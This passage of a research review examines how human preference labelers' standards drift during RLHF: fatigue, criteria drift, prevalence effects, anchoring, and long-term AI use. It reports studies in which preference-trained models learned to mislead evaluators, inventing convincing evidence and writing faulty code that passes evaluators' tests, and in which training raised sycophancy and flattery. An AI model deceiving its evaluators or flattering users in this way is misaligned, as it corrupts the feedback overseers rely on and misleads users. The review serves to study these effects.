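A labeler's condition can also change during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) separates a rater's stable characteristics from changes in the rater's state during annotation, and considers whether those changes could systematically distort labels and carry through into the trained model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracked individual annotators in CIFAR-10H, an image dataset for which each person labeled 200 images in sequence, with ten attention checks mixed in. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, passing only six of the checks. Another improved over the first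 images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The annotators' attention and skill changed, but presumably their standards for what belongs in each category did not.

General inattention shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Halving them to 0.5 and 0.125 reduces the gap between A and B to 0.25, and A's share to 56%. This moves choices towards 50% but never past it, so it cannot turn a majority for A into a majority for B. Selective inattention can reverse that majority, and it seems more likely because checking facts takes more effort than noticing polish. A labeler too tired to check anything, with a weight of zero on accuracy and still 0.25 on polish, chooses A 38% of the time, the same share as a labeler who has come to care three times as much about polish. The developer could tell the two cases apart only by letting the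 labeler rest and asking again.

Some labels don't reflect a settled standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on the context, to answers people give without having any preference. If someone without a preference answers differently a week later, their standard hasn't changed, because they didn't have one.

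### Labelers who are misled more often

Labelers can also keep the same standard but be wrong about the response they apply it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's output before and after preference training. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

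| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the outputs became hardly any more correct.

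Nothing in these results suggests that the evaluators' standards changed. Wen and colleagues asked them a factual question and paid them more for getting it right ($3 against $1.50 in the question-answering task). The same people judged both versions of the model without knowing which was which, so a general change in their standards should have affected both. They also tried at least as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes per question and 558 seconds per program, compared with 540 seconds per program for the untrained model. The outputs did change. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

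One way to tell a misled labeler from one with a new standard is to point out the error and ask again. A labeler who was fooled will usually withdraw their approval, while one who has come to care less about accuracy may not mind the error.

It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models saw none of the passage. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and training encouraged it to sound correct instead.

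Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. Under roughly the original conditions, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had found. With a newer base model, step-by-step reasoning, and the full passage for both the policy and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving the models the full passage. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators cannot read everything.

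The rerun is strong evidence that this result came from withholding information from the models, but it covers only one of the three setups. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut off, but they did not retrain a model on that task or repeat the human study. The evaluators' mistakes are still a good example of people being fooled without their standards changing, even if ordinary training produces fewer outputs that fool them.

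In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after preference training, a large increase. But empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks. Someone who saw only the ratings might have thought the evaluators had lowered their standards.

### Changing the question or the display

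Developers sometimes change how they ask for a judgment. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this to make people's choices fit the formula that a training algorithm assumes, without altering what those people valued. They taught subjects a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The subjects then chose between pairs of short clips of the vehicle moving.

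Even someone who fully accepts those values can choose in more than one way. Suppose there are two clips, each three moves long. In the first, the vehicle collects two coins while driving away from the goal, for a total of −1. In the second, it drives straight towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The first clip has the higher total reward, but its moves fall further short of the best ones available because the vehicle now has to drive back. This shortfall is called regret, and it is lower in the second clip.

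Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one method or the other:

- They displayed each clip's total reward or regret on the screen, without telling anyone to use it. About 40 people in each group took part, and their choices moved significantly towards whichever number they saw.
- They trained people to calculate total reward or regret and to choose accordingly, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training worked.
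- They changed only the wording of the question. This had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

A reward model fitted to these choices would put more weight on total reward or on good driving, even though the value of a coin never changed. This counts as drift if people keep choosing the new way after the display is removed or the old question returns, because they have then adopted a new standard, even if their deeper values are the same. If they go back to choosing as before, only the way their choices were measured had changed.

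Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. Training on total reward carried over, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. But each group's training also included its own version of the question, so the wording may partly explain the successful transfer.

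Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A developer who starts telling labelers what their work is for could therefore shift the labels even if the model's output stays the same.

### An experiment that would isolate drift

To find out whether reading a model's output changes people's standards, researchers would need labelers who have read a lot of it and labelers who have not, and would need both groups to judge the same responses. The experiment could go as follows:

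1. Save responses to the same prompts from an early policy and a late one.
2. Randomly assign recruits to two groups. One labels the policy's output over several rounds. The other spends the same hours on unrelated labeling, so that both groups get equal practice at the work.
3. After a rest, have both groups judge the same mixture of early and late responses, in random order, under the same instructions, and without knowing where each response came from.
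4. Collect comparisons as well as ratings of single responses. Include some responses with known errors, and show some items twice without saying so.

Suppose the early response is A, with its score of 2.25, and the late one scores 3.25. Suppose also that exposure has raised the bar from 1 to 2. The thumbs-up rates are then:

| | Unexposed labelers | Exposed labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Early response | 78% | 56% |
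| Late response | 90% | 78% |

An ordinary training project has figures only for new labelers on early responses and experienced labelers on late ones. Both are 78%, so nothing would appear to have changed, even though the policy had improved and the labelers had become more demanding. Separating the two changes also requires figures for new labelers on late responses and experienced labelers on early ones. Comparisons between early and late responses would not supply them, because both groups would prefer the late response 73% of the time.

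If exposure changed how much weight labelers give each quality, the two groups would disagree on pairs that set one quality against another, such as A and B. If instead the late responses were just more misleading, both groups would approve more of the wrong ones. The known errors help check whether exposed labelers have become better at spotting mistakes, which would make them harsher without changing what they want. The experiment would not by itself explain why exposure had an effect. One possible explanation is criteria drift, in which people revise their criteria as they grade.

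Anthropic re-rated its older models in 2022 but followed only part of this design, because the pool of workers had changed and there was no unexposed group.

### Hidden repeats

Showing people the same item twice reveals how much their labels vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Nearly a third of their choices changed, but this could happen without any drift in their standards. A labeler with a fixed standard who picks the better response with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%.

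The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose labelers repeat 100 judgments of A against B. If the weight on polish stays at 0.25, about 24 judgments will switch from A to B and about 24 from B to A. If the weight rises to 0.75 between the two sessions, 39 will switch from A to B and only 14 from B to A. Overall agreement is only slightly lower in the second case, 47% instead of 53%, but most of the switches are now from A to B.

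Repeat labels have to be compared with the same person's earlier labels, because different people disagree so much. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was modest, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but individual annotators were highly consistent when they rated the same pairs again after a long delay. The researchers reversed the order of the two responses on the repeat. In preference data, this would keep someone who habitually picks the left-hand response from appearing consistent. They also included pairs of identical responses to detect annotators who had stopped paying attention.

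*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats to check whether annotators became more or less easily annoyed as they worked. It studied the phrase "rather than", which became seven times as frequent in language-processing papers between 2019 and 2026, probably because of language models. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled. They worked in two batches on different days, with the 2019 and 2026 texts shuffled together and the sources hidden. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers, giving 80 repeats per person. Because the annotators judged each use by itself, the repeats could reveal a change in their threshold for annoyance.

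| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats given the same label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changes to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changes from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 uses labeled annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 2026 uses labeled annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The repeats show no clear movement in either direction, but they are a weak test. Both annotators found fewer than one use in ten annoying, so 80 repeats would include only a few annoying ones. The repeats also came from within a batch, so they could not test the most suspicious change, the second annotator's rise from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches. That annotator's rate was flat within each batch. Repeating some first-batch items on the second day would have tested whether the annotator had become stricter or had just received more annoying items. Over the whole labeling order, the rise was suggestive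 but not significant (p = 0.07).

The first annotator's case is a reason to be careful about relying on people's own impressions. They reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, but the rate for 2026 texts was practically the same in both batches. The rate reached 18% in a separate set labeled later, although that set contained different items.

The comparison between years is more reliable. Both annotators found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They judged both sets in the same sessions without knowing the source, so drift cannot explain much of the difference. But the study had no readers who were new to the phrase, since anyone who reviews papers in 2026 has already seen it many times. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest varying how many uses people read before the scored items begin, which would at least show whether further exposure makes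 them less tolerant.

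## How judging outputs changes the judge

People often work out what they want from a model while grading its output. Their judgments can also shift when clear errors become rare, when a model suggests an answer first, or when they are tired. Most of the research on these effects involved tasks other than preference labeling, so how well it applies to labelers depends on how closely those tasks resemble labeling.

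### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners experienced in building language-model products write tests for a model's output. GPT-3.5 had listed up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, with a sentence about each one and no hashtags. In sessions of up to 40 minutes, the practitioners chose or wrote criteria and rated outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a tool called EvalGen then picked the automatic tests that best matched their grades.

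Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones to fit the model's outputs. Two people had required every listed item to be a proper noun and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned #Nike into "Nike", and had to decide whether that broke the rule against hashtags. Several people wanted to go back and change earlier grades. One said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with their previous grades.

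Criteria drift can make a labeler stricter or more lenient. Labelers become stricter when they add a criterion for a quality they previously gave no weight, and more lenient when they accept outputs that meet a criterion mostly rather than fully.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that their participants just needed more time to settle on their criteria, because the criteria changed in response to the particular model's behaviour. A different model would make different mistakes and so prompt different criteria, much as teachers revise a marking scheme once they see which errors their students make. If so, every new policy in iterated preference training could lead evaluators to revise their criteria again. But the sessions were short and covered one model, so they could not show whether criteria eventually settle.

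The study's task also differed from preference labeling. The practitioners graded single outputs instead of choosing between two, and they invented their own criteria, whereas paid labelers usually work from instructions. Some practitioners may have been discovering what they had wanted all along. One said that grading had revealed rules missing from the prompt.

### Learning or overfitting

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recorded people's criteria for a good answer before and after they saw models' answers. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had sought help in one of those fields. For each of three prompts, such as a request for advice on losing weight, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria, then about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and adding or revising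 criteria.

The experts first wrote criteria based on their professional knowledge, then turned to presentation after seeing the answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before seeing the answers, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. The teachers wrote none about visual formatting before and an average of 1.8 each afterwards. The experts may still have held their earlier criteria, since the second count covers only new or revised ones.

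Some of the new criteria addressed mistakes in the models' answers. After one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. Other criteria copied what the models had done well. After one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to give such a verdict right away. Experts, lay users and the language models that did the same exercise all shifted their criteria towards features already in the answers.

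Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting to the examples. They attribute it to people revising their beliefs when they see new evidence, and tending to revise them in the same direction when they see the same evidence. They worry about this more for experts, who are valuable because they know things the output lacks, than for lay users, who may need to see an answer to know what helps them.

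One way to answer the question, which neither team tried, would be to have people apply their old and new criteria to answers from a different model. Criteria that reflect learning should still help people pick out better answers, while overfitted ones would favor answers that resemble the first batch. Szymanski and colleagues also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without answers to read, so part of the change may come from having more time. The convergence suggests that labelers who all read the same policy's output may come to agree more without getting better at judging it, which would mislead a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality.

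### When clear cases become rare

In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed people dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from blue to purple, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. When threatening faces became rare, for example, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change.

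Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) review these experiments in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* and note that the effect is most reliable when people get no feedback, do not know how common the target is, and have no clear reference standard. Results are mixed for tasks with a clearer standard, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Judging whether a response is helpful or offensive is probably closer to judging research proposals than to matching faces.

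Feedback on accuracy can change how people judge rare cases. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) used an image-labeling app to collect judgments from 803 people, many of them medical students, on whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Melanomas made up either 50% or 20% of each block of 80 images. When the app told people after every image whether they were right, they were more reluctant to report melanomas in the 20% blocks and missed more of them. Without feedback, they were very slightly readier to report melanomas in the 20% blocks, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.47).

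Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern with 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, who looked for blast cells, a possible sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

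Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their two kinds of error in balance. Someone who gets 20% of targets and 20% of non-targets wrong will make ten misses and ten false alarms in 100 images if 50 contain targets, but four misses and 16 false alarms if only 20 do. In the second case, someone who learns of each mistake will notice mostly false alarms and become more cautious about reporting a target, while someone without feedback has no such reason to change.

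Professional experience offers limited protection against missing fakes when they are rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked 78 people to compare faces with ID photographs. Of these, 24 had checked identity cards for a living and 54 had not. Both groups missed a larger share of the fakes when 10% of the cards were fake than when half were.

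Training with feedback can also affect later work. In Wolfe's study, people were less willing to report melanoma in the next block after a 20% block with feedback, and more willing after a 50% block with feedback. The effect was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the delay between blocks made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one.

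### The prediction for labelers of an improving model

Iterated training should make gross errors rarer, so labelers who get no feedback might start to count milder faults as errors. Suppose errors have a severity of 8 if they are gross and 4 if they are moderate, and a labeler rejects any response with a severity above 5:

| | Gross errors | Moderate errors | No errors | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
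| Early policy | 50% | 25% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Later policy | 10% | 45% | 45% | 2.6 |

With a fixed cut-off, the labeler's rejection rate falls from 50% to 10%. If the cut-off instead moves half as far as the average severity, it drops to 3.8 and moderate errors count as well. The labeler then rejects 55% of the later policy's responses, up from 50%, even though the policy has improved a great deal.

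A rising standard would mostly affect ratings of single responses, since a standard that rises equally for both responses cancels out of a comparison. It could still change comparisons if labelers first rule out responses with errors they consider too serious and then choose the most polished of the rest. For example, a labeler who tolerates moderate errors would choose a polished response with a moderate error over a plain response with none. If the labeler became stricter, they would rule out the polished response and choose the plain one, as if they had started to give accuracy more weight.

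With reliable feedback, the prediction is the opposite. If gross errors are rare and a reviewer corrects the labelers' mistakes, most corrections will concern responses the labelers wrongly rejected, so they should become more lenient. Training examples might matter too. Wolfe's results suggest that labelers who trained with feedback on a set with many gross errors would start the real work more ready to reject responses than those who trained on a set with fewer.

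Nobody appears to have tested these predictions by varying how many gross errors preference labelers see. The closest evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The paper analysed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

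For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share went up in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when people cast most of the votes. This is what a rising bar should look like: people find fewer answers good enough but rank them as before. (The stronger model's share did fall in the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few models.)

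The site-wide data also fit the prediction. A typical model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

Changes in who voted cannot explain all of the rise, since votes from the same network address also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Harder prompts do not seem to be the reason either, because controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts only reduced the main estimate from 1.71 to 1.63. But the log did not include the prompts themselves, so subtler changes in what people asked could still matter.

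It is much less clear that judging answers on the site caused the change. First-time voters also became harsher, by 1.25 points per month, so people were arriving with higher standards. Controlling for the number of earlier votes cast from an address reduced the rise from 1.90 points to 1.50. Within a given month, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers, but that may be because demanding people vote more often. Seeing a strong model's answer in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, which is evidence against an immediate contrast effect but not against a slow one.

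Chen and colleagues also cannot tell whether judges raised their standards or examined answers more closely, or separate the effect of improving models from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. The votes establish that judgments of unchanged models became harsher, and rising standards are the most likely explanation, but the votes do not show that standards rose because bad answers became rarer.

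Developers can correct for this kind of drift without knowing its cause. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise for a given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applies a similar correction to people's ratings of AI-generated research ideas, based on how the rating of a control idea changed between two waves.

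### Anchoring on a model's suggestions

People who see a model's answer before giving their own tend to stay close to it, a form of anchoring. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label each paragraph of interview transcripts about AI policy in India with topics from a list of 20. Each expert labeled one transcript unaided and another that already had GPT-4's labels, which they could correct. Two experts labeled each of the four transcripts, one with GPT-4's labels and one without.

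The experts' agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement expected by chance, averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions biased the experts. The higher agreement could also mean that GPT-4 reminded them of topics they would otherwise have missed, and the study had no independent set of correct labels to check against. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Agreement was higher with suggestions for every transcript, but the gap ranged from 9 to 48 points, and differences between individual experts may account for some of that.

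An earlier stage of the study gives better reason to suspect anchoring. Two experts drew up a list of topics using the model's list, and two did so without it. The aided pair mostly merged or deleted the model's topics and ended up with 12, while the unaided pair produced 27. The final list, which all four agreed on, included five topics that weren't on the model's list, among them policing and surveillance.

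Anchoring changes labels while the suggestion is on the screen. Choi and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts after the suggestion is gone, so it may depend entirely on the display, like the effect of on-screen scores on people's choices in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments. Topic labels also depend little on taste, and someone comparing two responses does not normally see a model's opinion of them.

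Anchoring would affect preference data if the labeling tool showed labelers the reward model's choice. Suppose labelers pick the better of two responses 60% of the time unaided, but only 45% of the time when the tool recommends the worse one. In those cases, 55% of the new labels would repeat the reward model's mistake, and retraining on them would reinforce it.

### Fatigue and distress

Fatigue can look like a change in standards. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 17% to 28% of healthy cases. Fatigue could explain this rise, but so could concept change, if the radiologists had widened their idea of what counts as suspicious. Telling the two apart would also require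 knowing how many cancers they missed, because a wider category should reduce misses, while fatigue could increase both misses and false alarms.

Attention checks do not always catch fatigue. In the CIFAR-10H image-labeling data, nine annotators passed the dataset's checks even though their accuracy dropped by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions. This drop could be measured because the images had known correct labels. Preference judgments usually have no correct answer to compare against, so a similar decline could go unnoticed, or be mistaken for standards drift unless the same people judged the responses again after a rest.

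Distress is a more speculative explanation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that labelers under sustained strain come to prefer responses that immediately comfort and validate the user. The strain could come from prompts about abuse or self-harm, or carry over from other work such as content moderation. The paper has no data on preference labelers, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from moderation and safety labeling. It predicts that the preference grows with exposure, but this can only be tested with companies' private records.

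The paper shows how a small shift could survive training. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and makes labelers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response in those cases. The overall share of labels favoring that response then rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this adds 0.12 to the difference in reward, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy's odds of giving the comforting response more than triple. Hiring more labelers under the same conditions would not remove the bias, because they would err in the same direction.

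### Stricter, more lenient, or closer to the model

| Direction | What changes the judgments | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Labelers meet new kinds of error and add criteria | Five of nine practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study |
| Stricter | Clear errors become rare and nobody gives feedback | Dots, faces and research proposals; no significant effect for skin lesions or blood cells |
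| More lenient | Clear errors become rare and labelers get accurate feedback | Skin lesions and blood cells, with novices and professionals |
| More lenient | Labelers relax a criterion that the model often fails | Two practitioners' rule about proper nouns |
| Towards the model | Labelers base criteria on features of the outputs | Experts and lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' study |
| Towards the model | Labelers see a model's suggestion first | Four policy experts assigning topics |
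| Depends on what labelers stop checking | Fatigue | Radiologists and image annotators |
| Towards comforting responses | Distress | A proposal without data |

Several of these effects could act on the same labeler. Someone might become stricter about mild errors while excusing a habit that every response shares, leaving their average rating almost unchanged. Effects that shift labelers' standards towards the model's behavior are a particular problem for iterated training, because they lead people to reward what the policy already does. A developer would see labelers approve of the new policy and agree with one another, as they would if the training had succeeded.

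## How repeated AI use changes what people prefer

Someone who uses an AI assistant every day for a month may come to judge its answers differently. They may also start asking it things they used to ask a friend, or open it more often out of habit. Only the change in judgment counts as standards drift. Most studies that follow people over time looked at other changes, so it matters what each one measured.

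### The same people 22 months later

In late 2023, researchers collected the PRISM dataset of preferences from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, then rated responses from a pool of 21 models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025.

By the follow-up, the share of participants who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Their stated preferences hardly changed. When shown their 2023 descriptions, 488 of the 530 participants (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Participants could then edit the text, and 46.8% did so, changing 121 characters on average. The researchers sorted the contents into 20 topics and found that only the wish for personalised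 guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

This is the longest follow-up available, but it is a weak test of whether preferences change. People could see their old answer, and agreeing with it took less effort than rewriting it. More than half left the text untouched, so the topic counts could not change much. The rise in personalised guidance amounts to about 40 people, or one in six of those who edited anything. That rise is also hard to interpret, because participants had just finished a series of conversations in which they had to say which model seemed most personalised to them.

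The descriptions were also broad. People asked for an AI that was honest, unbiased or polite, and someone could want all of that in both years while coming to care three times as much about polish. Not everyone returned, either. The 530 people who did resembled the original group in gender, education and region but were somewhat older, and those whose views had changed most may have been more or less likely to return.

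A stronger test would have had people rate some of the 2023 responses again. It would have needed many repeat ratings, because individual judgments are noisy even within a few minutes. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, their highest-rated conversation was also their highest-ranked only 68.8% of the time.

### Models trained on the old preferences

PRISM-X also offers indirect evidence from what people chose. Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the 2023 ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a separate representation of each user. In blind conversations, the returning participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale, and the personalised version 5.8 points higher.

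Models trained on ratings from 2023 still wrote responses that people liked in 2025. Much of their advantage came from writing longer responses, but that taste for length lasted too. The result rules out a reversal of what people want, but not a moderate change in how much they value different qualities, because a model trained on slightly outdated preferences could still beat one not trained on them.

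Training changed the model's manner too. Another language model scored the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (unwarranted agreement and flattery) and relationship-seeking (acting as a friend more than as a tool). The last column below multiplies each increase by the extra rating points that went with it when length was held constant:

| Trait | Increase after training | Rating points per point of the trait | Implied gain in rating |
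|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These are associations, so the estimates of the gains are rough. They suggest that people liked the trained models mostly for their concrete, tailored answers and partly for their flattery.

Kirk and colleagues call this an "amplification-reward cycle", in which training strengthens the traits people reward and people then reward those traits again. They observed one round of the cycle and did not train on the 2025 ratings. The same cycle would occur without any change in people's standards if labelers had a fixed weakness for flattery.

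### Five days of relationship advice

At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. For one group the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. For another it had summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third it had a profile drawn from a long survey. Most ratings rose with each session:

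| What participants rated | Change per session | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Its competence | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Its usefulness | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Uptake of its advice | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Appropriateness of its responses | −0.001 | 0.00 |

Cohen's d expresses a change as a multiple of the spread in the ratings. Here the spread excludes differences between people, so the effects look larger than they would under the usual calculation.

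Personalisation had no significant effect on closeness, competence, usefulness, regret about sharing information, or the number of impossible suggestions people accepted from the chatbot in a final test. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute several of the changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every group talked to a chatbot, so the study cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of other things that happened over the five days, such as answering the same survey repeatedly or discussing a new topic each day. The results also exclude the roughly 10% of people who started the sessions but did not finish.

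Ratings of closeness measure attachment, so the ratings of competence and usefulness are more relevant to whether people's standards changed. The group without personalisation gave steadily higher ratings on both, even though its chatbot had not changed. These users may have lowered their standards, or they may have learned how to get more out of the chatbot. The rating of appropriateness, which is the closest to a judgment of the responses themselves, stayed flat.

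The study also found that participants became more willing to say it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot (up 0.47 points) or tell it intimate things (up 0.74). Afterwards, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier comfort levels. People whose chatbot had the survey profile were more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation was (d = 0.29).

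### Choosing an AI for emotional support

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments with a combined 944 people. Each person recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

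Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. In their sample, though, 67.7% of the people who talked to the AI had already asked for one before the chat, and that share rose by only 2.4 points afterward. Among those who talked to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell by 16.7 points, from 62.2%. Most of the gap between the groups after the chat therefore came from people who talked to a sympathetic stranger and wanted to do so again. The comparison is rough, because the question before the chat concerned one particular experience and the question after it concerned a future one, and no group answered both without a chat in between.

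In the experiments, people who had asked for the AI also enjoyed talking to it more than people who had asked for a human and got the AI, even though a language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both groups. This is a problem for anyone who trains on users' ratings, because if a product gradually attracts more people who want to talk to an AI, its ratings could rise without any change in the responses or in anyone's standards.

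A month-long study, run with OpenAI, is better evidence on exposure to AI. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had personal topics, some had non-personal topics, and some could talk about anything. Before and after, they said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a person:

| Conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
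|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4%, 31.9% | 82.1%, 76.5% |

Over the whole sample, the changes were small (d = 0.12 in each direction). The group with non-personal topics is the most informative, because its members used the same product every day and their preferences barely changed. Daily use did not make people more inclined to confide in an AI unless they talked to it about something personal, or were at least free to.

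Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the study, 981 remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded hundreds for missing daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked talking to ChatGPT every day were probably among those lost, which would exaggerate the shift towards AI. The answers also describe only what people intended to do, because Shi and colleagues did not track whom they actually turned to. None of these questions was about how good a response was.

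### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

People who get used to an assistant that always agrees with them might come to expect agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people over three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's view, the neutral one took no side, and the challenging one argued back. A fourth group completed the opening and closing surveys without talking to an AI.

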